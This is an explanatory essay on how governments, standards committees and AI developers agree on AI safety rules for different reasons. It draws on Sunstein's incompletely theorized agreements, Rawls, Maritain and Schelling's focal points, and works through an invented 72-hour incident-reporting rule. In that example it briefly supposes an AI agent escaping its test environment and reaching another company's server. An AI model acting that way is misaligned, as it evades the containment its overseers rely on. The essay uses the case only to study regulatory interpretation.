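# How standards bodies and governments agree on AI safety rules without agreeing on the reasons

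## Safety standards, and what agreeing without a shared reason means

Governments, companies and technical committees have written many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s, and people who want different things often support the same rule. One government may favour testing AI models before release because it fears that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Another may want to know how far its rivals have got, and a company may accept the tests because it expects a licensing law if it refuses. Diplomats and engineers have long made agreements that parties can sign for different reasons, and much of the current set of common rules for AI safety appears to rest on such agreements.

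### Standards, laws, treaties and pledges

A standard is a published document that sets requirements, methods or definitions for common use. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The international standards bodies' definition, given in Electropedia under *standard* (2013), adds that a recognised body must approve the document and that the people behind it must reach consensus, which in this field means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues. The definition is deliberately minimal. The aim it gives is "the optimum degree of order in a given context", and a note adds benefit to the community. It does not mention safety, rights or trade, so an engineer who wants fewer accidents and an exporter who wants fewer problems at customs can both work under it.

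A law binds everyone in its scope, whether they agreed to it or not. World trade rules call a mandatory specification a "technical regulation" and a voluntary one a "standard", according to ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). The leading example of binding AI law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

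A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually reaches companies only through laws those states then pass. A voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Non-binding arrangements are quicker to adopt and draw in more participants because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, according to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) from K4DD, a British research programme on development. In September 2026 leading American AI companies signed such a pledge at the White House. They promised internal evaluations of their models, independent external audits and board oversight, as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By early November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

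### Who writes them

A standards body writes standards through committees. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, created in 2017. Two non-governmental organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it jointly, and the members of both are national standards bodies. By June 2025, SC 42 included 60 countries, each with one vote, as K4DD notes.

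Its membership is mixed. The United States supplies the chair and the secretariat, while in late 2024 experts from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China led the five main working groups (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, counted the United States, China and Russia among its participating members at its May 2026 meeting. ISO also lists outside organisations with liaison status, among them the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, the European Trade Union Confederation and Consumers International. These countries and organisations are unlikely to all have the same idea of what an AI standard is for.

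Europe has its own committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which belongs to the two European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. More than 300 experts from 24 countries came to its plenary in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. The trade union confederation also takes part, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. JTC 21 writes harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of EU law. Its purpose is stated more openly than in the international definition. According to iTeh's catalogue entry *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its task is to serve European market and societal needs and to underpin EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values". The committee is also told to consider adopting SC 42's documents. JTC 21 can therefore take a text from SC 42, where American and Chinese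 experts lead working groups, and adopt it for a new reason, which is to support European values.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and guidance. It also prepares early texts, called "zero drafts", for standards bodies led by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. NIST's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The new term comes from an executive order that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". For now, TechRadar notes, the order defines "super intelligence" as the technologies that federal law already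 calls AI. A typical product of the centre is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring uplift (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it), open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest counterpart to the American centre. According to ABC News figures, the American centre has a budget of $10 million a year, and the British institute has about eight times as much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither has direct regulatory power over developers.

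Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They write their own safety policies and negotiate test agreements with governments. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release that EIN Presswire carried.

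### Rule, reason and reading

Parties to an agreement can agree or disagree about the rule, the reason for it, and the reading of it. The rule is the text that sets out what somebody must do and by when. The reason, or justification, is why a party says it supports the rule. The reading is what a party takes the rule to require in a given case.

The American centre's practice stayed in place while the official reason for it changed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the conversion of the Safety Institute as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" reform. The department complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, in a passage quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. It promised to enhance American innovation and keep AI systems secure. Yet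 the centre kept testing frontier models much as it had under the previous president, according to two people who spoke to Transformer in July 2026.

The new reason did affect the centre's work. The centre renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit its new instructions, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Nobody has shown that the change of purpose caused the halt in publishing, and ABC News reports that the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. But an office has more reason to withhold its results when it tests models for national security than when it tests them to inform the public.

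Trade law provides for states that have different rules but share the same objectives. Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* asks states to consider accepting each other's technical regulations as equivalent, even where the texts differ, if the foreign regulation fulfils the objectives of their own. In AI safety, the parties more often have different reasons for agreeing to the same rule.

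Parties that agree on a rule for different reasons can still read it the same way when its wording clearly settles a case. When the wording does not settle a case, people ask what the rule is for, and the parties give different answers. Two regulators with the same aim can also read a rule differently, because they can disagree about the facts.

### What the parties want

Some parties want to prevent loss of control or mass harm. They think a capable AI system might act against its operators' wishes in ways nobody can reverse, or might give a small group the means to kill a great many people. How urgent these risks seem depends heavily on how capable people expect AI to become, and how soon. FAI's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), a post from an American think tank, observes that some people in the field expect that AI systems will soon do all human cognitive work on their own, while others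 think this is impossible or decline to take it seriously. Fear of losing control will not lead these sceptics to back a rule, but they may well back it for other reasons.

The case for protecting fundamental rights starts with the person affected by a decision. The European Commission argues in *AI Act*, its public explanation of the law, that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly in hiring or in an application for public benefits. On this view, wronging a single applicant matters even when there is no risk of catastrophe.

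Officials whose purpose is national security worry mainly about adversaries, and they may guard what they know about a model's weak points. The release that EIN Presswire carried refers to a clear understanding in government of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition". Developers frequently give the government's testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

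Exporters, and the officials who look after their interests, want common rules because they give access to markets. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* says the aim is to keep regulations and standards from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, and the WTO encourages its members to build on international standards for that reason. An exporter may care less about what a rule requires than about whether the next country applies the same one.

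Technological sovereignty is a state or bloc's ability to build and govern the technology it depends on without needing another's permission. Governments tend to talk about leadership, which is a related but larger ambition. The European Commission presents the AI Act as putting Europe in a position to lead globally. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST said that its programme on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) would strengthen American dominance in AI, and it made leadership in international standards bodies a priority. Europe and the United States both have a practical interest in drafting standards, because a state whose experts write the standard has less adapting to do afterwards.

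The wish to avoid stricter law is the hardest purpose to document, because hardly anyone states it. People who have it talk about flexibility and innovation instead. ExecutiveGov reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, urges "risk-based, context-specific" governance and industry-led standards. A company might use such language because it wants to keep legislators away or because it sincerely believes engineers write better technical rules than parliaments do, and outsiders often can't tell which.

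Most parties have more than one of these purposes. The European Commission names safety, fundamental rights, uptake, investment and innovation in a single sentence, so even people within one institution may disagree about what a rule is for.

### An invented example: report within 72 hours

Suppose four parties adopt this rule: a frontier developer shall report a serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The parties and the rule are invented, but governments are already working on how to handle AI incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. NIST's centre has issued key practices for incident readiness and response, and a White House task force is reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

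| Party | Why it backs the rule | What it counts as an incident | Who should be told | What should become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Early warning of systems that escape control | Near misses too, even in internal tests | Sister institutes abroad | Technical findings, so that others can fix the same flaw |
| Rights regulator | Redress for people whom AI has harmed | Harm to individuals, including unfair decisions | The regulator and the people affected | Almost everything |
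| Security ministry | Knowledge of attacks and theft | Intrusions, stolen models, help with weapons | A few officials with clearance | Nothing until the danger has passed |
| Developer | Proof that a licensing law is unnecessary | Grave harm outside the company | One office, in confidence | Yearly totals |

This disagreement does not show when the parties sign. It would show if an AI agent broke out of its closed test environment and reached another firm's server, even if engineers noticed within the hour and shut it down before it did any damage. Each party could cite the word "serious" in the rule to support its own position. The safety institute would say the rule exists to catch this kind of event. The rights regulator would see no injured person and therefore no serious incident. The ministry would first ask whose server it was. The developer would object that tests are there to find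 such behaviour, and that a duty to report it would penalise whoever tests most carefully.

In a second case, the alliances are reversed. Employers have used the developer's model to sort job applications, and an academic discovers that for four months it marked down everyone over fifty. The regulator wants a report immediately. The institute and the ministry have little interest, and the developer says the employers are responsible because they chose this use. It is even unclear when the reporting period begins, since the developer could have "learned" of the problem when the academic wrote to it or when its own staff confirmed the finding.

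In a third case, a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All four agree that this is serious, and the developer reports it on the second day, but they disagree about who else should be told. The ministry wants the theft kept quiet while it looks for the thief. The institute wants to warn its counterparts abroad, where the copy may already be running. The regulator asks whether the thief also took personal data and, if so, wants the people affected to be told. The rule does not say who must receive the report, so the developer has told one office in confidence and considers its duty done.

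The four reasons predict fairly well which way each party will argue, but not who will win, because that depends on the text and on who has the authority to interpret it. A fifth party that cared only about access to markets might accept any of these definitions, as long as one report satisfied every authority. None of the reasons in the table explains the figure of 72 hours. The institute might have preferred 24 hours, and the developer two weeks.

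Parties can reach and keep a rule like this one in several ways. They can agree on the text and leave out the reason, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They may settle on a number or format because each party expects the others to choose it. Negotiators sometimes pick a word such as "serious" because each side can read it in its own way. A standards committee can ask whether anyone still objects without asking members why they agree. Legislators and regulators can later give a voluntary text legal force, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Once the rule is in place, some parties follow it out of conviction and others only while it serves their interests.

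## Agreeing on a rule while disagreeing about why

The idea that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it comes from the study of courts. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and punishment as much as other people do, but they have to decide each case, and more cases are waiting. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) argues that law is possible despite these disagreements because judges mostly avoid the deep questions. They agree on a result and a modest explanation for it, and each judge keeps a private philosophy or does without one.

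Theorizing a subject completely, in Sunstein's sense, requires a general theory and every step from that theory to a conclusion in a particular case. Hardly anyone has both, and groups have them even less often than individuals. An agreement is incompletely theorized when the theory or any of the steps is missing, and somebody usually has to supply what is missing later.

### What people agree on and what they leave open

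People may agree on a broad principle without agreeing on what it requires. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Those who wrote new constitutions in Eastern Europe accepted many abstract provisions, and sharp disputes over the details followed. When American legislators created large regulatory agencies, they could agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or that it should leave "a margin of safety", but the agencies had to work out what those words meant. As Sunstein points out, much of the work of deciding what an agreement requires falls to people who never took part in it.

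People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about both the reasons for it and how it applies to particular cases. Many Americans accept that government may not restrict speech unless the speech poses a clear and present danger. Some accept this because they think free speech makes people better off overall, and others because they think each person has a right to speak. They also disagree about whether the principle would let officials stop a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

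Sunstein is most interested in agreement on outcomes. Two people can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without having a theory of criminal punishment. People may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe we have obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because some obscure species might yield a medicine. They can support it without first settling which reason is right. People who agree on an outcome usually do share a low-level principle, a reason that stays close to the case and fits several larger theories. For example, people can accept that an employer may not require an employee to commit a crime without having a view on how labour markets should work.

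One sentence can mix these kinds of agreement. In the hypothetical duty to report a serious AI incident within 72 hours, the deadline is exact, like the speed limit, but "serious" is open to interpretation, like "reasonable". The parties have therefore agreed much more firmly on the deadline than on which incidents must be reported.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, later explained that two of these kinds of agreement serve different purposes. Agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, lets people write a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines and practices lets them live under it afterwards.

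### Going down to particulars

Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people divided by an abstraction turn to a more particular question. This is the opposite of looking for a broader shared value when stuck on details.

He had already worked through an example in the Harvard lectures. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people wanted the penalties based on desert, which meant ranking all crimes by how bad they were and setting penalties to match. But the commissioners ranked crimes differently, and any of them could insist that the crime under discussion was worse than those already on the list, so the penalties might have kept rising. Other people wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost. But no evidence connected fine differences in punishment to differences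 in crime, and the commissioners were unlikely to accept deterrence as the whole purpose of punishment.

So the commission dropped both theories, started from the typical sentences that courts had given, and gave a specific reason wherever it departed from them. Stephen Breyer, the Supreme Court justice whose account Sunstein follows, said there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

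The commission could do this because it had a long record of past sentences to work from. A committee writing an early rule for frontier AI models has a much thinner record, mostly the practice of the companies the rule would bind. If the committee averages that practice, it will probably reach agreement quite easily, but it will also have made what companies currently do the standard for what they ought to do. Sunstein sees a similar risk in his own example, since the commission may have carried over ignorance, confusion or prejudice from the old sentences.

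### How well the argument fits a standards committee

Sunstein gives seven reasons for valuing these agreements in law. The simplest is that they let people who will never share a theory decide cases together. Another is that judges have limited time and ability, and a complete theory requires a lot of both. These two reasons apply directly to a committee of engineers and officials with a deadline.

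He also thinks the losing side loses less when a court gives only a narrow reason. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their larger view. Suppose a rights regulator fails to get unfair hiring decisions into a committee's definition of an AI incident. If the committee's reason is only that another authority already handles such complaints, the regulator can accept the text and raise the matter again at the next revision. This would be much harder if the committee had declared that AI safety is only about catastrophe.

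Leaving the theory open also lets people change their minds. Lawyers once disputed whether sex discrimination was like race discrimination, but most now take the comparison for granted. This flexibility may matter more in AI than in constitutional law, because AI systems can change a great deal while a standard is in force. A single theory is also usually too crude for the values at stake. For example, the usefulness of free speech to democracy doesn't easily explain why poetry should be protected. Similarly, a theory that bases AI rules only on the danger of mass death has no bearing on a rejected job applicant.

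Sunstein's argument from mutual respect applies less well to AI safety rules. He thinks judges should not attack the deepest convictions of litigants, or of each other, when the case does not require it. But an exporter who wants a single certificate accepted in every market has no deep conviction at stake. His last reason for favoring these agreements is that they suit a system that treats earlier decisions as fixed points. AI regulators have very few such decisions compared with the vast number available to courts.

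His account is about judges. He accepts large theories in democratic politics and notes their part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. He thinks judges should be more modest, partly because they have no democratic mandate of their own. Members of standards committees also lack one, which suggests that legislatures, rather than committees, should decide whether AI law exists mainly to protect rights or to prevent disasters.

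Sunstein admits that agreement does not make a rule good. A law that forbade people under twenty to work would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone agreed on what it meant. He also thinks that people should challenge a deep commitment when it rests on a demonstrable error of fact or logic. That exception could cover many disputes about AI, where much of the disagreement is about what the systems can do. Agreement on a broad principle can also conceal how far people disagree about particular cases, as he notes in a passage that Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004) reprints.

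### Maritain and the Universal Declaration

People who write about this subject often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted on 10 December 1948. In the popular version of the story, someone asked the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how countries with such different beliefs had agreed on it. As V. Bradley Lewis tells it, Maritain answered that a common list of rights was possible "provided no one asks us why".

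Maritain's own book gives a slightly different version. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled in *Man and the State*, published three years after the declaration, that people of strongly opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, saying "we agree on these rights providing we are not ...". So Maritain was repeating someone else's remark, and the people who made it may not have been the UN's drafters.

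Maritain did hold the view that the remark expresses. In November 1947 he told a UNESCO conference in Mexico City that the organisation's purpose was practical, so its members could agree on convictions about action without sharing a view of the world. He believed that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, and he expected others to believe the same of theirs. A Christian and a rationalist might disagree about the reasons and still write a list of rights together. Maritain thought it mattered very much which of them was right, but he denied that either could require the other to accept his reasons as a condition of working together.

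The history of the drafting supports the story less than its popularity suggests. In 1947 UNESCO tried to find the philosophical principles behind human rights by surveying people around the world. It sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies, as the anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). A committee of experts sent a report on the answers to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was preparing the declaration under Eleanor Roosevelt. Most members of the commission apparently did not know about the project, and some were angry. The commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

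The survey became famous after historians rediscovered it in the late 1990s, and scholars used it to answer the charge that human rights were a Western idea. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, considers it implausible that the survey showed human rights to be universal. He found replies that UNESCO never published and letters from people who refused to take part. One was from Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over.

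This history suggests only that a UN commission could finish a text on human rights after declining to use a report on their foundations, not that philosophers compared their reasons and then set them aside.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who considered natural rights fictions, complained that the declaration gives no good reasons for what it asserts. Maritain would have replied that demanding common reasons would have prevented any declaration. A more serious problem behind the complaint is that two governments that value freedom for different reasons may have agreed only on the word, if its meaning depends on those reasons. The problem is much smaller for a rule that gives a number. A Christian and a rationalist can agree on how long seventy-two hours is, though they may still disagree about when the period starts.

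### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The American political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar idea by asking how a free society stays stable. A society that guarantees basic liberties will produce many religions and moral outlooks, because people are free to choose them. Rawls needed to explain why people with such different views would keep supporting the same constitution. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the constitution for its own moral reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon gives the example of Catholics, who might find those reasons in their natural law tradition, while secular humanists would find theirs elsewhere.

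Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular questions could agree on abstract constitutional principles. Sunstein does not deny that this happens, but he is more interested in people who disagree about principles but can still agree on a particular case.

Rawls contrasted overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that parties keep only while the balance of power or interest makes it worthwhile. His example was religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, and each tolerated the other because it could not win. Either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough. What the parties would do if power shifted in favour of one of them therefore distinguishes the two arrangements.

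The text of a rule doesn't show why companies agreed to it. For example, four AI companies, two in each of two countries, might sign the same rule giving government testers thirty days with a new model before its release. In the first country, one company's directors might believe they owe it to strangers not to expose them to unmeasured dangers, while the other's believe citizens have a right to know what is about to enter their lives. In the second country, each company might accept the delay only because its rival has to accept it too.

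Then a newcomer that has signed neither agreement enters both markets. In the second country, the thirty-day delay now puts the two companies behind a competitor that doesn't have to wait, so the agreement is no longer worth keeping. The delay is just as much of a disadvantage in the first country, but the directors' reasons for accepting it still apply. They might give in anyway, since a moral reason makes leaving harder but doesn't prevent it. Even so, the first agreement will probably last longer.

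An agreement that people support on moral grounds can survive a shift in power and still depend heavily on the evidence. Suppose ten years of tests find nothing dangerous. The directors who worried about harming strangers would then have less reason to continue, while those who believe in the public's right to know would have almost as much reason as before.

The people who support a rule also get replaced. In 1994 Sunstein used *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision on abortion, as an example of agreement without theory. Judges might refuse to overrule it because they respected precedent, thought it protected women's equality or privacy, or believed that abortion bans did not work. The court overruled it in 2022, after its membership had changed. A judge who arrived later and found none of these reasons convincing had no need to honour the agreement. By contrast, the American testing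 centre continued its evaluations of frontier models after a new government had replaced the reason for them.

### People who worry about present and future AI

AI policy researchers have long been split between those who concentrate on harms people can already observe, such as biased algorithms and facial recognition, and those more concerned about what far more capable systems might do later, including causing a catastrophe. In 2021 two researchers proposed that these groups make incompletely theorized agreements on particular policies, without waiting for one side to convince the other.

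They argued first that experts who present a united front influence policymakers more than scattered groups do, and that the time for shaping AI policy may be short because public attitudes and institutions become harder to change. They supported this with the history of other technologies. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for their research. Nanotechnology researchers let a public quarrel in 2003 reduce their whole field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to common goals and helped create the conditions for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

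Three hand-picked cases cannot show that unity caused the successes. The missile example also fits the proposal awkwardly. Those scientists spread a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so they seem to have shared a reason as well as a goal.

The two researchers set two conditions for this kind of agreement. The underlying disagreement should look intractable, at least for now, and the practical problem should be urgent. They acknowledged that both are judgements other people may reject. For example, someone who thinks AI policy can wait five years has no reason to cut the debate short.

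They thought several policies might meet the conditions. Both groups could support more caution about publishing AI research that others might misuse, one because of fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the other because of very advanced systems that anyone could build. Both could support action against disinformation, because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle present and future problems badly. Limits on technology that shapes people's opinions would appeal to critics of corporate surveillance and to people who fear that one generation could permanently fix its own values in place.

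The researchers saw agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons as a stopgap. They conceded that it may be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and the parties may discover only in the middle of a new dispute that they no longer agree. An early compromise on one policy could also end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a better policy.

They worried most about agreements too vague to act on. If both groups declare that developers should ensure responsible AI, they lose the chance to argue about their differences, and developers change nothing. Their remedy was to tie the agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. This follows Sunstein's move from abstract principles to particulars, and it demands considerably more than a call for people to get along.

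Other scholars have suggested Rawls's overlapping consensus as a basis for AI cooperation between cultures. That standard is even stricter, because each tradition would have to find its own moral grounds for the shared rules. A government that accepts a rule only for the sake of trade would not meet it.

Agreement on a measure also does not prove that people started from different theories. *Governance by Design* (2026), a preprint about societies of AI agents, compares existing governance frameworks and finds that all of them cover security controls, testing, monitoring and quality assurance. It argues that they overlap because they inherited the same picture of the problem, in which an organisation deploys an AI system and has to keep it under control. If that is right, the drafters' agreement on testing is less surprising, because they shared an assumption that none of them needed to defend.

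### When a new case arrives

Parties who agree on a rule but not on the reason for it have a problem when an unforeseen case comes up, because the wording does not settle it and they have no common purpose to consult. Sunstein replies that lawyers face this problem constantly and handle it by reasoning from analogy.

Courts have held that an employer may not fire somebody for agreeing to serve on a jury. Suppose another employer fires a worker for refusing to commit perjury. A judge compares the similarities and differences between the two cases, then looks for a low-level principle that explains why the law protects the juror, and settles on one about employers and crimes. That principle also covers the second worker, so the judge can conclude that the law should protect both without needing a theory of employment.

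The agreement on the juror's case had some reason behind it, a low-level principle that people with very different philosophies can accept. A committee that publishes a requirement with no explanation gives later readers less guidance than Sunstein's judges have.

But analogies can support opposite conclusions. An American law set a minimum sentence of thirty years for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale, and a man named Smith traded his gun for cocaine. Most of the Supreme Court thought this was like using the gun as a weapon, because the trade put a firearm into the hands of people engaged in crime. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it was quite different, since Smith had threatened nobody. Sunstein agrees with Scalia. The judges could argue by analogy without large theories, but they still had to decide the case by vote.

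The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a perfect judge called Hercules, who builds a comprehensive theory of each area of law and decides cases from it. Dworkin argued that a judge who calls two cases alike is already relying on a principle, and should test that principle against more and more cases until it becomes part of a general theory. Sunstein accepts that this is partly true, and that reasoning by analogy can produce areas of law that make sense separately but conflict with each other. He replies that real judges work in groups, have little time, and must respect decisions that Hercules would throw out for the sake of consistency.

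That answer is convincing for an established court. It relies on earlier decisions that judges follow even when they dislike them, and on somebody with the authority to decide. Sunstein himself thinks that analogy may give less definite answers outside law, where people lack those fixed points.

AI safety rules often lack both a court to interpret them and someone to bring a case. Among the frameworks that *Governance by Design* compares, only the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI provide for courts to interpret the rules. Both do so through human-rights complaints, which require a person whose rights are at stake. For example, a job applicant could bring a complaint if a hiring model marked her down for her age. But if an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and hurts nobody, there may be no one to bring a case, even though a safety institute would most want a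 ruling on this sort of incident.

Regulators could build up their own stock of decisions. Suppose one rules that a developer must report an escaped AI agent because the agent reached a computer outside the company. A safety institute and a security ministry could both accept that reason. When the next agent reaches a contractor's machine, officials can ask whether a contractor counts as outside the company, which is much easier to answer than what AI safety is for. Regulators would have to publish their rulings and reasons so that others could apply them to new cases.

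The order in which incidents arrive would still matter. Sunstein concedes that a system built on analogy is highly arbitrary in this respect, because later decisions depend on which questions happened to come up first. If the first ruling is about a stolen model, officials may judge later incidents by whether an outsider got in, and an unfair hiring model will seem to fall outside their responsibility.

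## How parties settle on the same number or format

Parties can rarely derive a specific number from their reasons for a rule. The parties to the invented incident rule could still have agreed on 72 hours quite easily, because European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Each negotiator knows that figure and expects the others to know it, which may be enough if they mainly need a deadline that everyone will accept.

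Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each party does best by matching the others, even if they prefer different options. Drivers who disagree about other things still want to use the same side of the road, and two offices that exchange records want to use the same file format.

### Two governments and two formats

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, want AI developers to report incidents in one format so that the two governments can share the reports. Northland has built its database around format A, and Southland around format B. Each would rather switch to the other's format than have the two countries use different ones.

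| | Southland chooses A | Southland chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Northland chooses A | Northland 3, Southland 2 | 0 for both |
| Northland chooses B | 0 for both | Northland 2, Southland 3 |

Matching on A and matching on B are both stable, because a government that switched alone would see its payoff fall to zero. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. The payoffs don't favour A over B, so two rational governments that choose at the same time cannot use them to work out how to match.

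Each might instead choose at random. Let q be the probability that Southland chooses A. Northland then expects 3q from choosing A and 2(1 − q) from choosing B. It will choose at random only if these are equal, so q = 2/5. Southland therefore picks its own favourite, B, with probability 3/5, and by the same calculation Northland picks A with probability 3/5. Both choose A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both choose B with the same probability. They match 48% of the time, and each expects 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2.

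Insisting on its own format is a poor gamble for either government, since it would get 2 by giving way if the other held firm. For any larger prize L and smaller prize S, each government's expected payoff is LS/(L + S), which is always less than S. But if both give way at once, each adopts the other's format and they still don't match. They need a shared cue for who should concede, and it does not have to be a good argument.

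This reasoning assumes that the governments gain nothing if their formats differ. If a cheap program could convert one format into the other, so that each government got 2.5 when both kept their own, neither would switch for a payoff of 2, even if one format were the obvious choice.

### Schelling's focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often solve this problem by looking for an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. He wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key" (quoted in Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, 2020). In an informal survey, he asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon, as the American Economic Association recounts.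 The station is no better for a meeting than a library or a bar, but each person could expect the other to think of it.

He thought this also worked between opponents. Two commanders who want to stop advancing without a destructive battle may both halt at a river. Even if this leaves one of them with less land, he accepts it because he can't think of another line where he would expect the enemy to stop.

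One of Schelling's questions had the same payoffs as the two formats. Two players, A and B, had to name heads or tails without communicating. If both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both said tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's, even though heads favoured A. Random pairs from these groups would have matched about 58% of the time. The A players would have averaged $1.66 and the B players $1.25, so nearly all of the gain over $1.20 would have gone to A, the side the convention favoured. The sample was small and the survey informal, but the pattern matches his theory's prediction.

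An option can stand out because of its payoffs, as an equal split does, or because of its label, such as its name, its place in a list or the fact that people used it last time. Experimenters prefer to test labels because hardly anyone likes a label such as the letter X for its own sake, whereas people may choose an equal split because they like equality.

### What happens when the parties want different outcomes

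Later experiments showed that labels can be weak when the players' interests differ. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), asked people to imagine that they had been matched with a student at the University of Chicago and that both would win money if they named the same skyscraper. When each player would win $100 whichever building they matched on, 90% of 60 people chose the famous Sears Tower, which would make 82% of random pairs match. The researchers then raised one player's prize to $101, with the building determining which player got the extra dollar. Only 60% of 99 people now chose the Sears Tower, so a one-dollar difference had removed most of the landmark's advantage.

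The same researchers gave players two options called X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, and the expected matching rate was 64%. The researchers then made the prizes unequal, keeping the smaller at $5 and raising the larger. The rate fell to 38% when the larger prize was $5.10, below the 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins. It was 46% at $6 and 47% at $10. At $6 and $10, most players chose the option that paid them more. At $5.10, players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than players who would earn less, so many pairs failed to match because each player chose the option that paid the other more.

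Higher stakes do not seem to help people coordinate when the prizes are unequal. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, divided the payoffs by ten in one condition and tripled them in another. Larger sums made people choose the obvious label more often when the prizes were equal, but did not change how often they matched when the prizes were unequal.

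Focal points did better in an experiment that looked more like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), two players saw a nine-by-nine grid with a base for each of them. Each player secretly claimed some of the discs on the grid, which were worth money. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. A disc's distance from a base didn't affect its value, but it gave the players an obvious rule, which was to claim the disc nearer their own base. In the comparison games, the discs were placed where this rule gave no guidance. The table shows games with two discs, where efficiency is the share of the available money that the players could expect to collect.

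| Value of the two discs | Left and right players who claimed the nearer disc | Efficiency when nearness gave a cue | Efficiency when it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 76% and 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 66% and 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
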